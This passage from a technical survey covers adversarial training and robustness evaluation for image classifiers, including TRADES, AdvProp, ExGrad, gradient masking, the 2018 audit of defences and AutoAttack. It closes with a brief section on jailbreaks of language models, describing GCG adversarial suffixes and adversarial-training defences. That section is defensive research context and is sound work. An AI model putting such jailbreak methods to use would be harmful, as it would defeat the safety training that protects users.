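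They blamed the averages that the two kinds of image shared in batch normalisation. To test this, they gave each kind of image its own normalisation layers and shared all the other weights. In another network they used group normalisation, which computes averages from each image separately.

| Training images | Normalisation used in testing | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 2,000-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
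| Clean only | Batch | 78.9% | – |
| Half clean | Batch, shared | – | 20.9% |
| Adversarial only | Batch | 62.3% | 39.2% |
| Half clean | Batch, adversarial layers | 64.4% | 38.3% |
| Half clean | Batch, clean layers | 79.3% | – |
| Half clean | Group | 67.5% | 39.0% |

Separate layers recovered almost all the robustness that the clean images had removed. Group normalisation did as well under attack, and its clean accuracy was 5.2 points higher than with training on adversarial images alone. Later work disputed how much the two sets of batch averages differ, but the group normalisation result doesn't depend on that. Since the comparison changes both the normalisation and the training images, some of the gain in clean accuracy may come from the normalisation rather than the clean images.

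The attack in these tests aimed for one randomly chosen class out of 1,000, which is harder than causing any misclassification. The robust accuracies would probably be much lower against an attack that could aim for any wrong class.

The shared-layer network's accuracy also depended heavily on the strength of its training attack. When Xie and Yuille trained with five steps instead of 30, its accuracy fell from 20.9% to about zero, while that of the network trained only on adversarial images fell from 39.2% to 35.9%. The shared-layer network's accuracy also kept falling as the test attack took more steps, whereas the adversarial-only network's levelled off. Testing with only a short attack would therefore have missed much of the harm done by the clean images.

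Xie and Yuille note that shared batch normalisation caused no such failure on ImageNet at a budget of 8, or on smaller datasets such as CIFAR-10. Their result is a reason for caution about clean images when the budget is large and the dataset is difficult, but not a reason to exclude them in general.

With separate batch normalisation layers for clean and adversarial images, a defender has to choose which layers to use at test time without knowing which kind of image is coming in. Sending every image through the adversarial layers keeps robust accuracy at 38.3%, but clean accuracy is then 64.4%, compared with 79.3% through the clean layers. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) avoids the choice by taking batch normalisation out.

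### Using adversarial images to raise clean accuracy

The same split works better when the adversarial layers aren't needed after training. At each training step, AdvProp, the method in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, uses the adversarial normalisation layers to compute PGD examples. It then passes clean and adversarial images through separate normalisation layers and updates the shared weights on the sum of the two losses, weighted equally. At test time, it uses only the clean normalisation layers. The attack is weak by the standards of robust training, with a budget of 1/255 to 4/255.

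For EfficientNet-B7, a large image classifier, AdvProp raised ImageNet accuracy from 84.5% to 85.2%. On ImageNet-A, a set of unmodified photographs that are hard for networks to classify, accuracy rose by 7.0 points to 44.7%. The ImageNet gain was at most 0.4 points for networks smaller than EfficientNet-B4 and at least 0.6 points for larger ones. These gains suggest that adversarial examples can improve clean accuracy.

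A simpler experiment in the same paper supports the idea that the order and handling of the two kinds of image matter. Training EfficientNet-B3 only on adversarial images gave 78.2% clean accuracy, against 81.7% for ordinary training. Training first on adversarial images and then on clean ones made up nearly all of the difference. For the larger B7, the same sequence gave 84.8%, slightly better than ordinary training.

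AdvProp was designed to improve clean accuracy, and *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* notes that its effect on robust error is unclear, so it isn't evidence that a network can gain both clean accuracy and robustness. It also takes much more computation than ordinary training. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that shortening AdvProp's training to limit total computation severely reduced its accuracy, and proposes a version that needs less computation.

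### TRADES

A network can fail on an attacked input in two ways. It may already misclassify the clean version, or it may classify the clean version correctly until the attack pushes it across the boundary between two classes. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, call the shares of inputs in these two groups natural error and boundary error:

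robust error = natural error + boundary error

Classifier A from the earlier example has 1% natural error and 98% boundary error, while classifier B has 5% and 0%.

Their method, TRADES, has one loss term for each kind of error. For two classes, it minimises the average of

φ(f(x)y) + max φ(f(x)f(x')/λ)

where f gives a score whose sign is the predicted class, φ is a loss that falls as its argument rises, and the maximum is over all x' within the budget. The first term is small when the clean prediction matches the label, and the second when the attacked prediction matches the clean one. For many classes, the usual form is

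J(x, y) + β · max KL(p(x) ‖ p(x'))

where p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much one list of probabilities differs from another), and β = 1/λ.

Zhang and colleagues proved that, for two classes, a loss built from these terms gives an upper bound on robust error, and that no tighter bound of this kind holds for every dataset. The proof uses the true maximum over x', but training only approximates it with PGD. A network trained this way can therefore still mask its gradients, as researchers later found when testing TRADES.

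The mixed loss and TRADES have the same clean term but differ in the rest.

| Part of the loss | Mixed loss | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Rise in the loss on the true label | Change in all the class probabilities |
| Target for the attacked input | True label | Network's output for the clean input |
| Label used by the attack | True label | None |
| Weight of the penalty | 1 − α, from 0 to 1 | β, any positive number |

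The mixed loss's penalty, which is the rise in loss on the true label, is similar to TRADES's KL divergence when the network classifies the clean input confidently and correctly. If an attack lowers the probability of the true class from 99% to 70% in a two-class problem, the loss rises by 0.35 and the KL divergence is 0.31. The two penalties differ greatly when the network is already wrong. If the attack lowers the probability of the true class from 20% to 10%, the loss rises by 0.69, but the KL divergence is only 0.04. The KL divergence is small because the prediction barely changed, so in TRADES only the clean term is left to correct the mistake.

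The TRADES attack doesn't use the true label, so it can't leak that label. It has to start slightly away from the clean image, because the divergence is at its minimum of zero at the clean image itself, so the gradient there is also zero.

Increasing β too far would make the network give the same answer to everything, since a constant output has no boundary error. The mixed loss doesn't have this problem at α = 0, because its adversarial term still contains the label. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the extremes with points on a line, where the correct label alternates after every interval of length ε. The most accurate classifier has 0% natural error and 100% robust error, and a constant classifier has 50% of both. An attacker who can move any point by up to ε can always reach an interval where the correct label is different. The robust error in this example therefore includes cases where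 the classifier was right to change its answer, which makes the example weaker evidence for a trade-off than the one by Tsipras and colleagues.

### What the TRADES weight does

Zhang and colleagues reported about 57% robust accuracy for TRADES, compared with about 47% for the best defence in the 2018 audit by Athalye and colleagues. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller advantage in *ExGrad*, where they trained 28-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and three seeds per method.

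| Training method | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, adversarial only | 83.0% | 53.4% | 49.1% |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 84.9% | 50.2% | 47.5% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.2% | 52.3% | 49.5% |
| TRADES, β = 9 | 82.4% | 53.1% | 49.9% |

Raising β from 3 to 6 increased accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.0 points and reduced clean accuracy by 0.7 points, though clean accuracy at β = 3 varied by nearly two points between seeds. Raising β from 6 to 9 reduced clean accuracy by another 1.8 points and increased accuracy under AutoAttack by less than half a point. A value near 6 looks sensible here, but the best value could differ for other networks and datasets.

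The ranking also depends on the attack used for evaluation. Under PGD, PGD training did better than every version of TRADES, but under AutoAttack it did worse than the versions with β = 6 and β = 9. Ye and colleagues selected each network's best checkpoint by its PGD accuracy on the test images. This probably helped PGD training most, because its robustness fell sharply in the second half of training.

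Adversarial logit pairing, another method from 2018, adds to the mixed loss a penalty on the squared distance between the class scores for clean and attacked versions of an image. Summers and Dinneen argued that it works partly by keeping the scores small, and that directly penalizing their size gives slightly more than half the benefit. Under 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10, logit pairing had 48.5% accuracy and plain PGD training had 45.3%. Under an attack that doesn't use gradients, the gap shrank from 3.2 points to 0.7, which is too small to be reliable with only 1,000 test images. A penalty that makes clean and attacked outputs more similar can evidently improve PGD accuracy more than robustness.

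### Different weights for different images

TRADES weights the divergence by the same β for every image. MART, which Yisen Wang and colleagues proposed in 2020, also multiplies it by 1 − p_y(x), where p_y(x) is the probability the network gives the true class on the clean image. The multiplier is 0.01 when that probability is 99% and 0.8 when it is 20%. MART also replaces the clean cross-entropy with a loss on the attacked image that compares the true class with the most probable wrong class. Clean images therefore have no loss term of their own, but they still affect training through the divergence and its multiplier, so α is a poor measure of how much clean data MART uses.

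In 2020, Haotao Wang and colleagues introduced once-for-all adversarial training, which gives the network the mixing weight as an extra input and varies it during training. A user can then adjust the balance between clean and robust accuracy without retraining, so one network can replace a set trained at different weights. The method also needed separate normalisation for clean and adversarial images, for much the same reason as Xie and Yuille's. The user still has to choose the weight before the network processes an image.

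### Clean networks as teachers

Clean data can also enter through a second network. Arani, Sarfraz and Zonooz (2020), in *Adversarial Concurrent Training*, trained a clean network and a robust network together. Each learned from the other's output, with weight t, and from the true labels, with weight 1 − t. They kept only the robust network after training.

On CIFAR-10, raising t from 0.1 to 0.5 improved the robust network's clean accuracy from 85.9% to 86.3% and its accuracy under 20-step PGD from 48.9% to 50.6%, so the two don't always trade off. At t = 0.9, clean accuracy was 84.9% and PGD accuracy was 55.1%. At t = 1, neither network was trained on labels, and both fell to 10% clean accuracy, which is no better than guessing.

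In the main CIFAR-10 comparison, the method had 84.3% clean accuracy and 53.6% accuracy under 1,000-step PGD, compared with 83.5% and 52.1% for TRADES. The evidence is promising, but it comes mainly from PGD, and the logit-pairing result is a reason to test such methods with other attacks.

Studies disagree about whether a clean network makes a good teacher. Zhou and Pei describe some methods that train the robust network to match a clean network's predictions, and others that treat those predictions as harmful and use a larger robust network instead. They try to reconcile the two approaches by considering separately whether the guidance is correct and how hard it is to learn. A clean network may have learned useful features that adversarial training neglects, but a robust network may be unable to reproduce its very confident predictions under attack. In this view, the teacher's output should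 convey useful information in a form that the robust network can learn.

### Can subtracting the clean gradient help?

A fixed α also doesn't adapt as the effects of the clean and adversarial gradients change during training. Conflict-aware adversarial training, a 2024 method, adjusts the update when the two gradients interfere. ExGrad, a method by Ye and colleagues, instead measures for every batch how each gradient affects the network's performance under attack.

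1. Compute the weight gradients of the clean loss, the adversarial loss, and the adversarial loss after a small harmful change to the weights. The last comes from an earlier method called adversarial weight perturbation (AWP).
2. Take a small trial step along each gradient, measure how the margins on the adversarial examples change, and restore the weights.
3. Choose three coefficients that add up to 1 and should improve those margins most, with a bound R on the length of the list of coefficients.
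4. Combine the gradients with these coefficients and update the weights.

The coefficients may be negative. In the penalty form of the mixed loss, a negative clean coefficient corresponds to a penalty weight above 1. For example, a clean coefficient of −0.1 and an adversarial coefficient of 1.1 give the clean loss plus 1.1 times the increase in loss caused by the attack.

With ExGrad, the clean coefficient soon became negative for almost every batch. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for the same network and budget as in the TRADES comparison.

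| Method | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWP | 82.6% | 56.5% | 51.1% |
| ExGrad, R = 0.8 | 83.8% | 56.5% | 51.3% |
| ExGrad, R = 1.0 | 81.2% | 59.0% | 50.7% |
| ExGrad, R = 1.2 | 79.8% | 59.2% | 50.0% |

At R = 0.8, ExGrad did slightly better than AWP on clean images and about the same under attack. A larger R allowed stronger subtraction, which raised PGD accuracy by up to 2.7 points but lowered both clean and AutoAttack accuracy. The coefficients are chosen to improve margins on PGD examples, so it isn't surprising that the gains didn't carry over to AutoAttack.

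Ye and colleagues tested the effect of the sign by fixing the clean coefficient and letting the method choose the other two, with R = 1.0.

| Clean coefficient | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84.9% | 55.5% |
| 0 | 83.3% | 56.4% |
| −0.1 | 81.8% | 57.1% |
| −0.2 | 81.2% | 57.4% |

Subtracting the clean gradient raised PGD accuracy more than removing it did. Each reduction in the coefficient α, above or below zero, lowers clean accuracy and raises PGD accuracy, though the PGD gains get smaller. This looks like the usual trade-off continuing past α = 0. The sweep doesn't include AutoAttack, and the network's other results show that PGD gains at this R can come with a small loss under AutoAttack.

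Rescaling each update to the length of AWP's gradient barely changed the results, so larger steps don't explain most of the PGD gain. Even when the clean coefficient was negative, the complete update usually pointed partly along the clean gradient, because the two adversarial gradients overlap with it. Subtracting the clean gradient therefore usually means that the model learns less from clean images but doesn't unlearn them. At R = 0.8, no batch late in training had an update that pointed against the clean gradient, while at R = 1.2, 22% did.

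The best evidence for the full method comes from CIFAR-100, where R = 0.8 raised clean accuracy by 3.8 points over AWP and AutoAttack accuracy by 1.75. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the method beat AWP by 2.2 points under AutoAttack. It beat plain PGD training by only 0.6 points, with 2.3 points less clean accuracy. Ye and colleagues used the test images to choose checkpoints here too. The controls on the clean coefficient all use R = 1.0 on CIFAR-10, so they can't show whether subtraction caused the CIFAR-100 gains. A better test would fix the clean coefficient at zero with R = 0.8 and evaluate with AutoAttack. ExGrad also takes 1.45 times as long per epoch as AWP.

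### Choosing a weight in practice

The perturbation budget should be set first, since it describes the attacks the network has to resist. The weight, α in the mixed loss and β in TRADES, should be tuned next. For α, 0 and 0.5 are natural starting points, and more values can be tested where accuracy changes quickly. If clean images sharply reduce robustness on a large dataset, group normalisation is worth trying before removing the clean images.

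At the chosen budget, each setting should be tested for both clean accuracy and accuracy under a varied set of strong attacks such as AutoAttack. PGD accuracy alone would have favoured R = 1.2 for ExGrad on CIFAR-10, the setting with the lowest accuracy of the three on clean images and under AutoAttack. The images used to choose the weight and the checkpoint should also be separate from those used for the final result.

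The choice between settings then depends on how often attacks occur and how much damage they do. If attackers change a share q of the inputs and all errors are equally costly, the expected accuracy is

(1 − q) · clean accuracy + q · robust accuracy

For Tsipras and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, at a perturbation limit of 8/255, training only on adversarial examples gives the higher expected accuracy when q, the share of inputs that are attacked, is above 54%. If an error on an attacked input counts ten times as much as one on a clean input, the threshold falls to about 11%.

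## How can one tell whether measured robustness is real?

Choosing a mixing weight requires measuring robust accuracy, which attacks can overestimate but not underestimate, because every error they cause is real but they may miss others. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender has to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs only one that does. Testing robustness therefore means trying hard to break the network and checking whether attacks fail for some reason other than robustness, such as gradient masking.

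### The 2018 audit

Athalye and colleagues examined nine white-box defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. None came with a proof of robustness. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning their design made their gradients useless to an attacker. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, within the perturbation budgets set by the original papers. They distinguished three kinds of obfuscated gradient.

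- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because part of the defence isn't differentiable. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so with ten levels 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros. Most small changes to the pixel leave the row as it was. The attack runs the defence normally in the forward direction, but uses a similar smooth function in its place when computing the gradient.
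- Stochastic gradients come from defences that randomise the network or the input. A single gradient describes one random draw, and the next prediction uses another. The attack averages the gradient over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT).
- Exploding or vanishing gradients come from defences that process the input through a long loop before classifying it. Computing the gradient back through the loop multiplies many factors together, and the result can be enormous or close to zero. The attack replaces the loop with an approximation, or searches only among inputs that the loop would leave unchanged.

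The table shows five cases for which the audit gives both the original result and its own. The budget is 0.031 on the 0 to 1 scale, except for the image transformations, which have an L2 budget.

| Defence | Gradients | Original accuracy under attack | Accuracy in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| The same with adversarial training | Shattered | 80% | 30% |
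| Image transformations, ImageNet | Shattered, some also stochastic | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |

Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training lowered the score to 30%, from 47% for PGD training alone, because the training attack had to work around the encoding and was weaker as a result. The original paper contained a warning, since examples transferred from another network reduced accuracy to 67%, well below the 80% under direct attack.

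The partly broken defence, Defense-GAN, still classified 55% of MNIST digits correctly under attack. It replaces each image with the closest one that a generative model can produce. Athalye and colleagues showed that the generative model can itself produce adversarial examples, so a perfect version of the defence would leave them unchanged and fail. The actual defence doesn't always find the closest image, which happened to make some of the attacks fail.

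Both of the defences without obfuscated gradients used adversarial training. At a perturbation budget of 0.015, PGD training had over 70% accuracy and the cascade method of Na and colleagues had 15%. Although the cascade method was a weak defence, Na and colleagues had measured its robustness properly. They had already tested it with a strong attack, so the audit couldn't get its accuracy below what they had claimed.

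Athalye and colleagues treat gradient masking that a network learns in training as a separate case from masking by a designed defence. With a designed defence, the attacker can usually find the component that spoils the gradient and replace it or average over it. A network that has learned to mask its gradients is an ordinary differentiable network with no such component, but its loss has an awkward shape. The attacker therefore has to search it differently, for example from other starting points or with another network's gradients.

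### Five warning signs

The audit also lists five results that should make a tester suspicious. Gomes's CIFAR-10 measurements show how the checks for most of them would turn out after one-step training. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below come from a network that Gomes trained with FGSM at a budget of 16/255.

One sign of gradient masking is that one-step attacks do more damage than multi-step ones. A multi-step attack should be stronger, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck. One-step training produces the opposite result. At a test budget of 8/255, the trained network had 77.0% accuracy under one-step FGSM and 0.0% under multi-step PGD. The sign is therefore missing from the networks in which learned masking is best documented. Gomes proposes also treating it as suspicious when multi-step attacks do far more damage than one-step ones, though an undefended network had 43.0%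 accuracy under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD.

Another sign of gradient masking is that black-box attacks do better than white-box ones, as already seen on MNIST. A gradient-free attack left the network with 1.0% accuracy at 8/255, far below the 77.0% under FGSM but slightly above the 0.0% under PGD. Whether this sign appears therefore depends on which white-box attack the tester chose. The same is true of the 2017 transfer tests, which exposed masking by comparing transferred attacks with direct one-step attacks.

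A third warning sign is that an attack still fails on some images when the perturbation size is unlimited. Such an attack could replace the image with a picture of something else, so accuracy should fall to zero. Unlimited PGD reduced the accuracy of every one-step-trained network to 0.0%, but Adversarial Interpolation, a published defence, kept 4.0%.

Random sampling may also find adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the perturbation budget, since an attack with useful gradients should do better than random guessing. Gomes didn't run this test. It would probably reveal little about a one-step-trained network, because PGD already finds errors on nearly every image. A random search that finds nothing isn't reassuring either, since random noise seldom fools even an undefended network.

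Finally, a larger perturbation budget may not make the attack more successful. Every perturbation within the smaller budget is still allowed, so true robust accuracy can't rise. Yet under FGSM, the FGSM-trained network's accuracy rose from 77.0% at 8/255 to 88.5% at 16/255. For a network trained with the least-likely-class attack, it fell only from 57.0% to 53.5%. Under PGD, the comparison was uninformative for the FGSM-trained network because its accuracy was already zero at 8/255.

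A tester who uses only FGSM could therefore see several of these signs in a network trained on one-step attacks, while one who uses PGD might see none. This is a minor flaw in the checklist, because PGD will already have shown that the network isn't robust. The checklist is more useful when accuracy stays high under PGD and the tester has to decide whether to trust that result.

### Passing the checklist without being robust

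Athalye and colleagues warned that the five signs might not cover every case, but researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence didn't rely on obfuscated gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed that parametric noise injection is a counterexample. This defence adds random noise to a network's weights or internal signals and learns how strong the noise should be.

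A 50-layer network trained on 100 ImageNet classes, using fast adversarial training with a budget of 4/255, had 50.9% accuracy under ten-step PGD. Adding noise to the weights raised this to 60.6%. When the attack averaged its gradient over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.5%, so the noisy network was less robust than the one without noise. Likewise, for a transformer trained on all 1,000 classes, noise raised PGD accuracy from 27.2% to 31.1%, but averaging over only five draws reduced it to 25.9%.

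The noise weakens every attack that relies on a single gradient, which may be why the checklist misses it. FGSM and PGD both get worse, but PGD remains stronger, as it should. The argument has a gap, however, because Popovic and colleagues relied on the inventors' claim that the defence passes all five tests and didn't repeat the tests on their own networks. They recommend adding EOT to the checklist but note that it won't catch every case. EOT can't help with learned masking in a network without randomness, since averaging identical gradients changes nothing.

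Gomes tried to replace the yes-or-no signs with numerical measures that take less computation than a strong attack. The two that worked best were the cosine similarity between FGSM and PGD perturbations, and the similarity between successive PGD steps. At a budget of 8/255, the FGSM-PGD similarity was between 0.65 and 0.77 for nine published defences, but only 0.45 for Adversarial Interpolation and 0.48 for another defence, Feature Scatter. When AutoAttack was used instead of PGD, the accuracies of these two fell from 73.5% and 67.5% to 39.0%, while none of the other nine lost more than 8 points.

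A low value is a good reason to run stronger attacks, but it doesn't measure robustness, since undefended networks can also score low on both measures. Gomes also notes that the values depend on the architecture, so a tester first needs a reliable robust network with the same architecture for comparison.

### Adversarial logit pairing

A multi-step attack can also make a network look more robust than it is if it runs for too few steps. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) trained ImageNet networks on mixed batches of clean images and PGD examples, using logit pairing to penalize differences between the class scores for clean and attacked images. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* reported 27.9% accuracy under white-box PGD at a budget of 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, apparently a large improvement on the previous best, which it gave as 1.5%.

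In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) tested the released network under the same threat model, with the same perturbation budget and a randomly chosen target class. They still used PGD but ran it for many more steps. The network's accuracy was 0.6%, and the attack produced the chosen class on 98.6% of images. The network's loss was bumpy around the images, which slowed the attack without removing the adversarial examples.

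They also noted that, unlike the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues, this training method included clean images in the loss and used an attack that aimed at a particular wrong class instead of seeking the highest loss. Neither choice makes a network fragile by itself, but Xie and Yuille's ImageNet network, whose training images were half clean, also kept losing accuracy as the test attack took more steps. For a model trained on a mixed loss, one PGD result is much less informative than a curve of accuracy against the number of steps. If the curve is still falling at the last point, the true accuracy is lower than the last measured value.

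### AutoAttack and attacks made for one defence

Testers who tune PGD by hand can easily choose a bad step size or stop too early. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to avoid this. It combines four attacks that need no tuning for each network.

1. A version of PGD maximises the cross-entropy loss. It begins with large steps and halves them when progress stalls.
2. The same method maximises a different loss, based on the gaps between class scores.
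3. A boundary attack looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction.
4. Square Attack changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help. It uses only the network's outputs.

The second loss deals with very large class scores, such as those that defensive distillation produces. In its basic form, it is

(highest wrong score − true score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

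Multiplying every score by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged, so larger scores alone don't mask the gradient from this attack.

The first three attacks all depend on gradients, so changing the loss doesn't help if the gradients point the wrong way. Square Attack covers such cases because it doesn't use gradients. It is usually less efficient than a gradient-based attack when the network has useful gradients, so neither type is enough by itself. AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Athalye and colleagues recommend the same rule because different attacks often succeed on different images. If two attacks each leave 50% accuracy but fool the network on different halves of the images, the combined accuracy is zero.

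Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than ten points. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reported a robust accuracy of about 74% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, a record at the time and far above the best result in the 2018 audit.

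The leaderboard restricts entries to networks that have generally non-zero gradients, make predictions without randomness and don't run an optimisation loop for each input. These rules closely match the three kinds of obfuscated gradients. They don't exclude masking that a network learns in training, so AutoAttack has to expose it.

AutoAttack is also a fixed set of attacks, chosen without knowledge of the defence. A tester builds an adaptive attack after the defence is complete, using everything known about how it works. If the defence adds noise, the tester averages over the noise. If the defence rejects suspicious images, the tester searches for misclassified images that it accepts. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on test data, because a defender who changes the defence afterwards needs a new attack. A test described as adaptive can still be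 unreliable. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose inventors had already tried to test them adaptively.

### Reinforcement learning and disrupted gradients

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents disrupted gradients as a benefit. In it, image classifiers learn by trial and error. The network picks a class at random, half of the time according to its own probabilities and half of the time uniformly among all classes, and learns from the choice only if it was correct. On CIFAR-10, this raised a six-layer network's accuracy under 250-step PGD from 5.0% to 55.8% and lowered its clean accuracy by about two points.

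Zou and colleagues attribute the gain to the network's smaller and less stable gradients. In an ordinary network, successive PGD gradients pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. With reinforcement learning, the similarity fell as low as −0.2, so each step of the attack often partly undid the one before. They also prove bounds on how far the loss can rise and the margin can fall during PGD. But the bounds apply to the path PGD takes, so they don't limit an attacker who takes another.

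The paper's other tests show that the adversarial examples still exist. AutoAttack's first component left the network with 16.7% accuracy, compared with 15.4% for ordinary training, and Square Attack left 12.0% compared with 11.6%. Examples transferred from an ordinary network reduced its accuracy to 8.3%, far below its accuracy under direct PGD. Zou and colleagues acknowledge this. Their conclusion that reinforcement learning makes adversarial examples harder to find without removing them is very close to the definition of gradient masking.

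Their PGD results also contradict one another across budgets. The main test allows an L2 change of up to 7.0, with pixels on the 0 to 1 scale. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so changing every one by 16/255 gives an L2 length of √3072 × 16/255, or about 3.5. The L2 budget of 7.0 therefore allows every change that a max-norm budget of 16/255 allows, and many others. True robust accuracy can't be higher under the larger budget, but the measured accuracy was higher for all four kinds of network.

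| Training | PGD, max-norm budget 16/255 | PGD, L2 budget 7.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.3% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial | 1.4% | 5.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.2% | 55.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, adversarial | 8.5% | 48.6% |

The L2 attack missed errors on at least half of the images for the network trained by plain reinforcement learning. The network's accuracy also barely fell as the L2 budget grew, from 75.0% at 0.25 to 69.1% at 2.0, which is another of the warning signs. The attack seems weak on some ordinary networks too. An undefended 18-layer network was still 46.1% accurate under it, and a pretrained one was 67.6% accurate. Zou and colleagues attribute these results to implicit robustness in the architecture, but Gomes's undefended 18-layer network had 0.0% accuracy under PGD at just 8/255.

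The combination of reinforcement learning and adversarial training has better support. After all of AutoAttack's components, it had 32.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 19.6% for adversarial training alone. The advantage was only about one point on CIFAR-100 and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where clean accuracy was lower by about 7 and 12 points respectively. Reinforcement learning took 2,000 passes through the data instead of 100, so the combined network may have trained on many more adversarial examples. A fair comparison would give both methods the same number. The paper gives the AutoAttack budget for CIFAR-10 as 7.0 without naming the norm, which makes these results hard to compare with others.

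### Differentiable doesn't mean informative

*Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a defense for CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes. The method uses the text to adjust how the model processes the image, then uses the image to adjust the text. It also averages predictions over 32 random variations of each image. Liu, Liu and colleagues argue that the method does not mask gradients because an attacker can compute valid gradients through every part of it.

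This argument can rule out some shattered gradients, but not learned masking. A valid gradient correctly describes how the loss responds to a very small change at one point, but it may not indicate where the loss is high elsewhere within the budget. For example, networks trained with FGSM have valid gradients that still lead one-step attacks to harmless points. Only attacks can show whether a gradient is useful over the distance the budget allows.

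Liu and colleagues also say that the method doesn't rely on randomised obfuscation, but elsewhere acknowledge that the random variations make its predictions stochastic. They therefore ran PGD with EOT and concluded that obfuscated gradients didn't explain the gain. Their figures make this conclusion less certain. The table covers models adapted with 16 training images per class and attacked with 100-step PGD at a budget of 1/255. DTD is a dataset of textures, and Caltech101 contains photographs of objects. FAP is an earlier method with fixed prompts.

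| Method and test | DTD | Caltech101 |
|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional prompting, main result | 57.6% | 92.0% |
| Bidirectional prompting, EOT test with one gradient per step | 22.9% | 68.6% |
| Bidirectional prompting, EOT test with four gradients per step | 19.3% | 60.4% |
| FAP, main result | 31.3% | 67.3% |

With four averaged gradients, the new method did worse than FAP's main result on both datasets. FAP's prompts don't change from image to image, so FAP probably has little randomness to average over. Liu and colleagues compared their EOT results only with those of another method that uses random variations, which did slightly worse. They don't comment on the difference between their EOT results and their main results. With one gradient per step, accuracy is already much lower than in the main results, so averaging explains only a small part of the difference, and the two tests must have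 differed in some other way.

Restarting PGD for a total of eight runs instead of one also lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 37.8% on DTD, and from 85.2% to 54.9% on a dataset of cats and dogs. The paper's AutoAttack test used only the two PGD-based components, so it left out the gradient-free attack, which is the component best suited to finding masking.

Some of the improvement may still be real. For models trained on ImageNet and tested on DTD without further training, accuracy was 28.7% under an attack that averaged four gradients, while the best method with fixed prompts had 19.5% under a ten-step attack. A complete AutoAttack run and an EOT test with many more gradients would give a better estimate of how much of the improvement is real.

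### Testing a mixed-loss model

Each mixing weight under consideration needs its own tests. The following procedure starts with the quickest checks.

1. Fix the norm and the budget, and set aside separate images for the final test.
2. Measure accuracy on clean images, under FGSM, and under PGD from random starting points. Accuracy under FGSM that is higher than on clean images suggests label leaking, and a collapse under PGD means that the FGSM result is worthless.
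3. Increase the number of PGD steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling. Try several step sizes, and a loss based on the gap between class scores as well as cross-entropy.
4. Increase the budget until accuracy reaches zero. Accuracy should fall steadily, and a budget that contains another should never give a higher accuracy.
5. Transfer examples from several separately trained networks, including an ordinary one. If they do more damage than direct PGD, the direct attack is missing errors.
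6. Run all of AutoAttack, including Square Attack.
7. If the model has random or non-differentiable parts, average over the former and approximate the latter. Then design an attack for whatever else is unusual about the model.
8. Count an image as correctly classified only if the model gets it right under every attack, and report that accuracy together with the budget and the list of attacks.

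## Do language models trained against attacks show the same problems?

A jailbreak is an attack that changes a harmful request so that a chatbot trained to refuse such requests complies. Adversarial training against jailbreaks uses a loss similar to the mixed loss. Gradient-based attacks on the trained models often fail where rewordings succeed. Similar reversals revealed gradient masking in image classifiers, but most of these results don't show masking in language models, because the two kinds of attack usually search different sets of inputs.

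### Changing tokens, embeddings or activations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each one into a list of numbers called an embedding. An attacker can't change a token slightly, the way they could slightly brighten a pixel. The best-known gradient-based attack on tokens, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds a short string to the request. It uses gradients to pick candidate replacements for the string's tokens, then runs the model on many of them to find which ones make the attack more effective.

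In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues introduced R2D2, a method that trains on GCG examples. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, avoided GCG's search over tokens by perturbing the embeddings directly. Their method, CAT, takes ten gradient steps within an L2 limit around each token's embedding. It uses 20 passes through the model per example, compared with 2,570 for R2D2, and by their count about 700 times fewer passes over the whole training run.

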